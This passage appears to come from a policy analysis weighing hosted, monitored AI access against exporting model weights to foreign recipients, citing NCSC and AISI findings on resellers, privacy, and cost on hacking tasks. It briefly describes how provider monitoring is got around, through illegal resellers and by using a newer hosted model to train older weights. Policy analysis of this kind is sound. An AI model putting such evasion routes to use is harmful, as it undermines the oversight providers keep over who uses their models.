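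Monitoring does not stop every attacker. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's finding sold access to hosted models, so some attackers got past the providers' checks on customers. A provider that discovers a reseller can at least close the account.

But a hosted service is worth less to the recipient than the weights. According to AISI, users who hold the weights can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks, and count on it not to change or disappear. A foreign ministry would want all of these, and would be unlikely to want an American company to see its requests. The provider can also withdraw a hosted service, which reassures the exporter but would worry the buyer.

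Recipients may also prefer open-weight models because they cost less. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability on short tasks, cost $0.28 at advertised prices. A recipient that can run a comparable model without monitoring for about a fortieth of the price has little reason to accept a monitored older one. The hosted model would have to be cheaper, or noticeably better than the open ones.

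A recipient given older weights and access to a newer hosted model could use the newer model to train the older one. Experiments so far suggest that the older model would usually remain weaker than the newer one, but that the gap would narrow if the older model were larger or could reason for longer. A recipient with enough computing power could arrange both.
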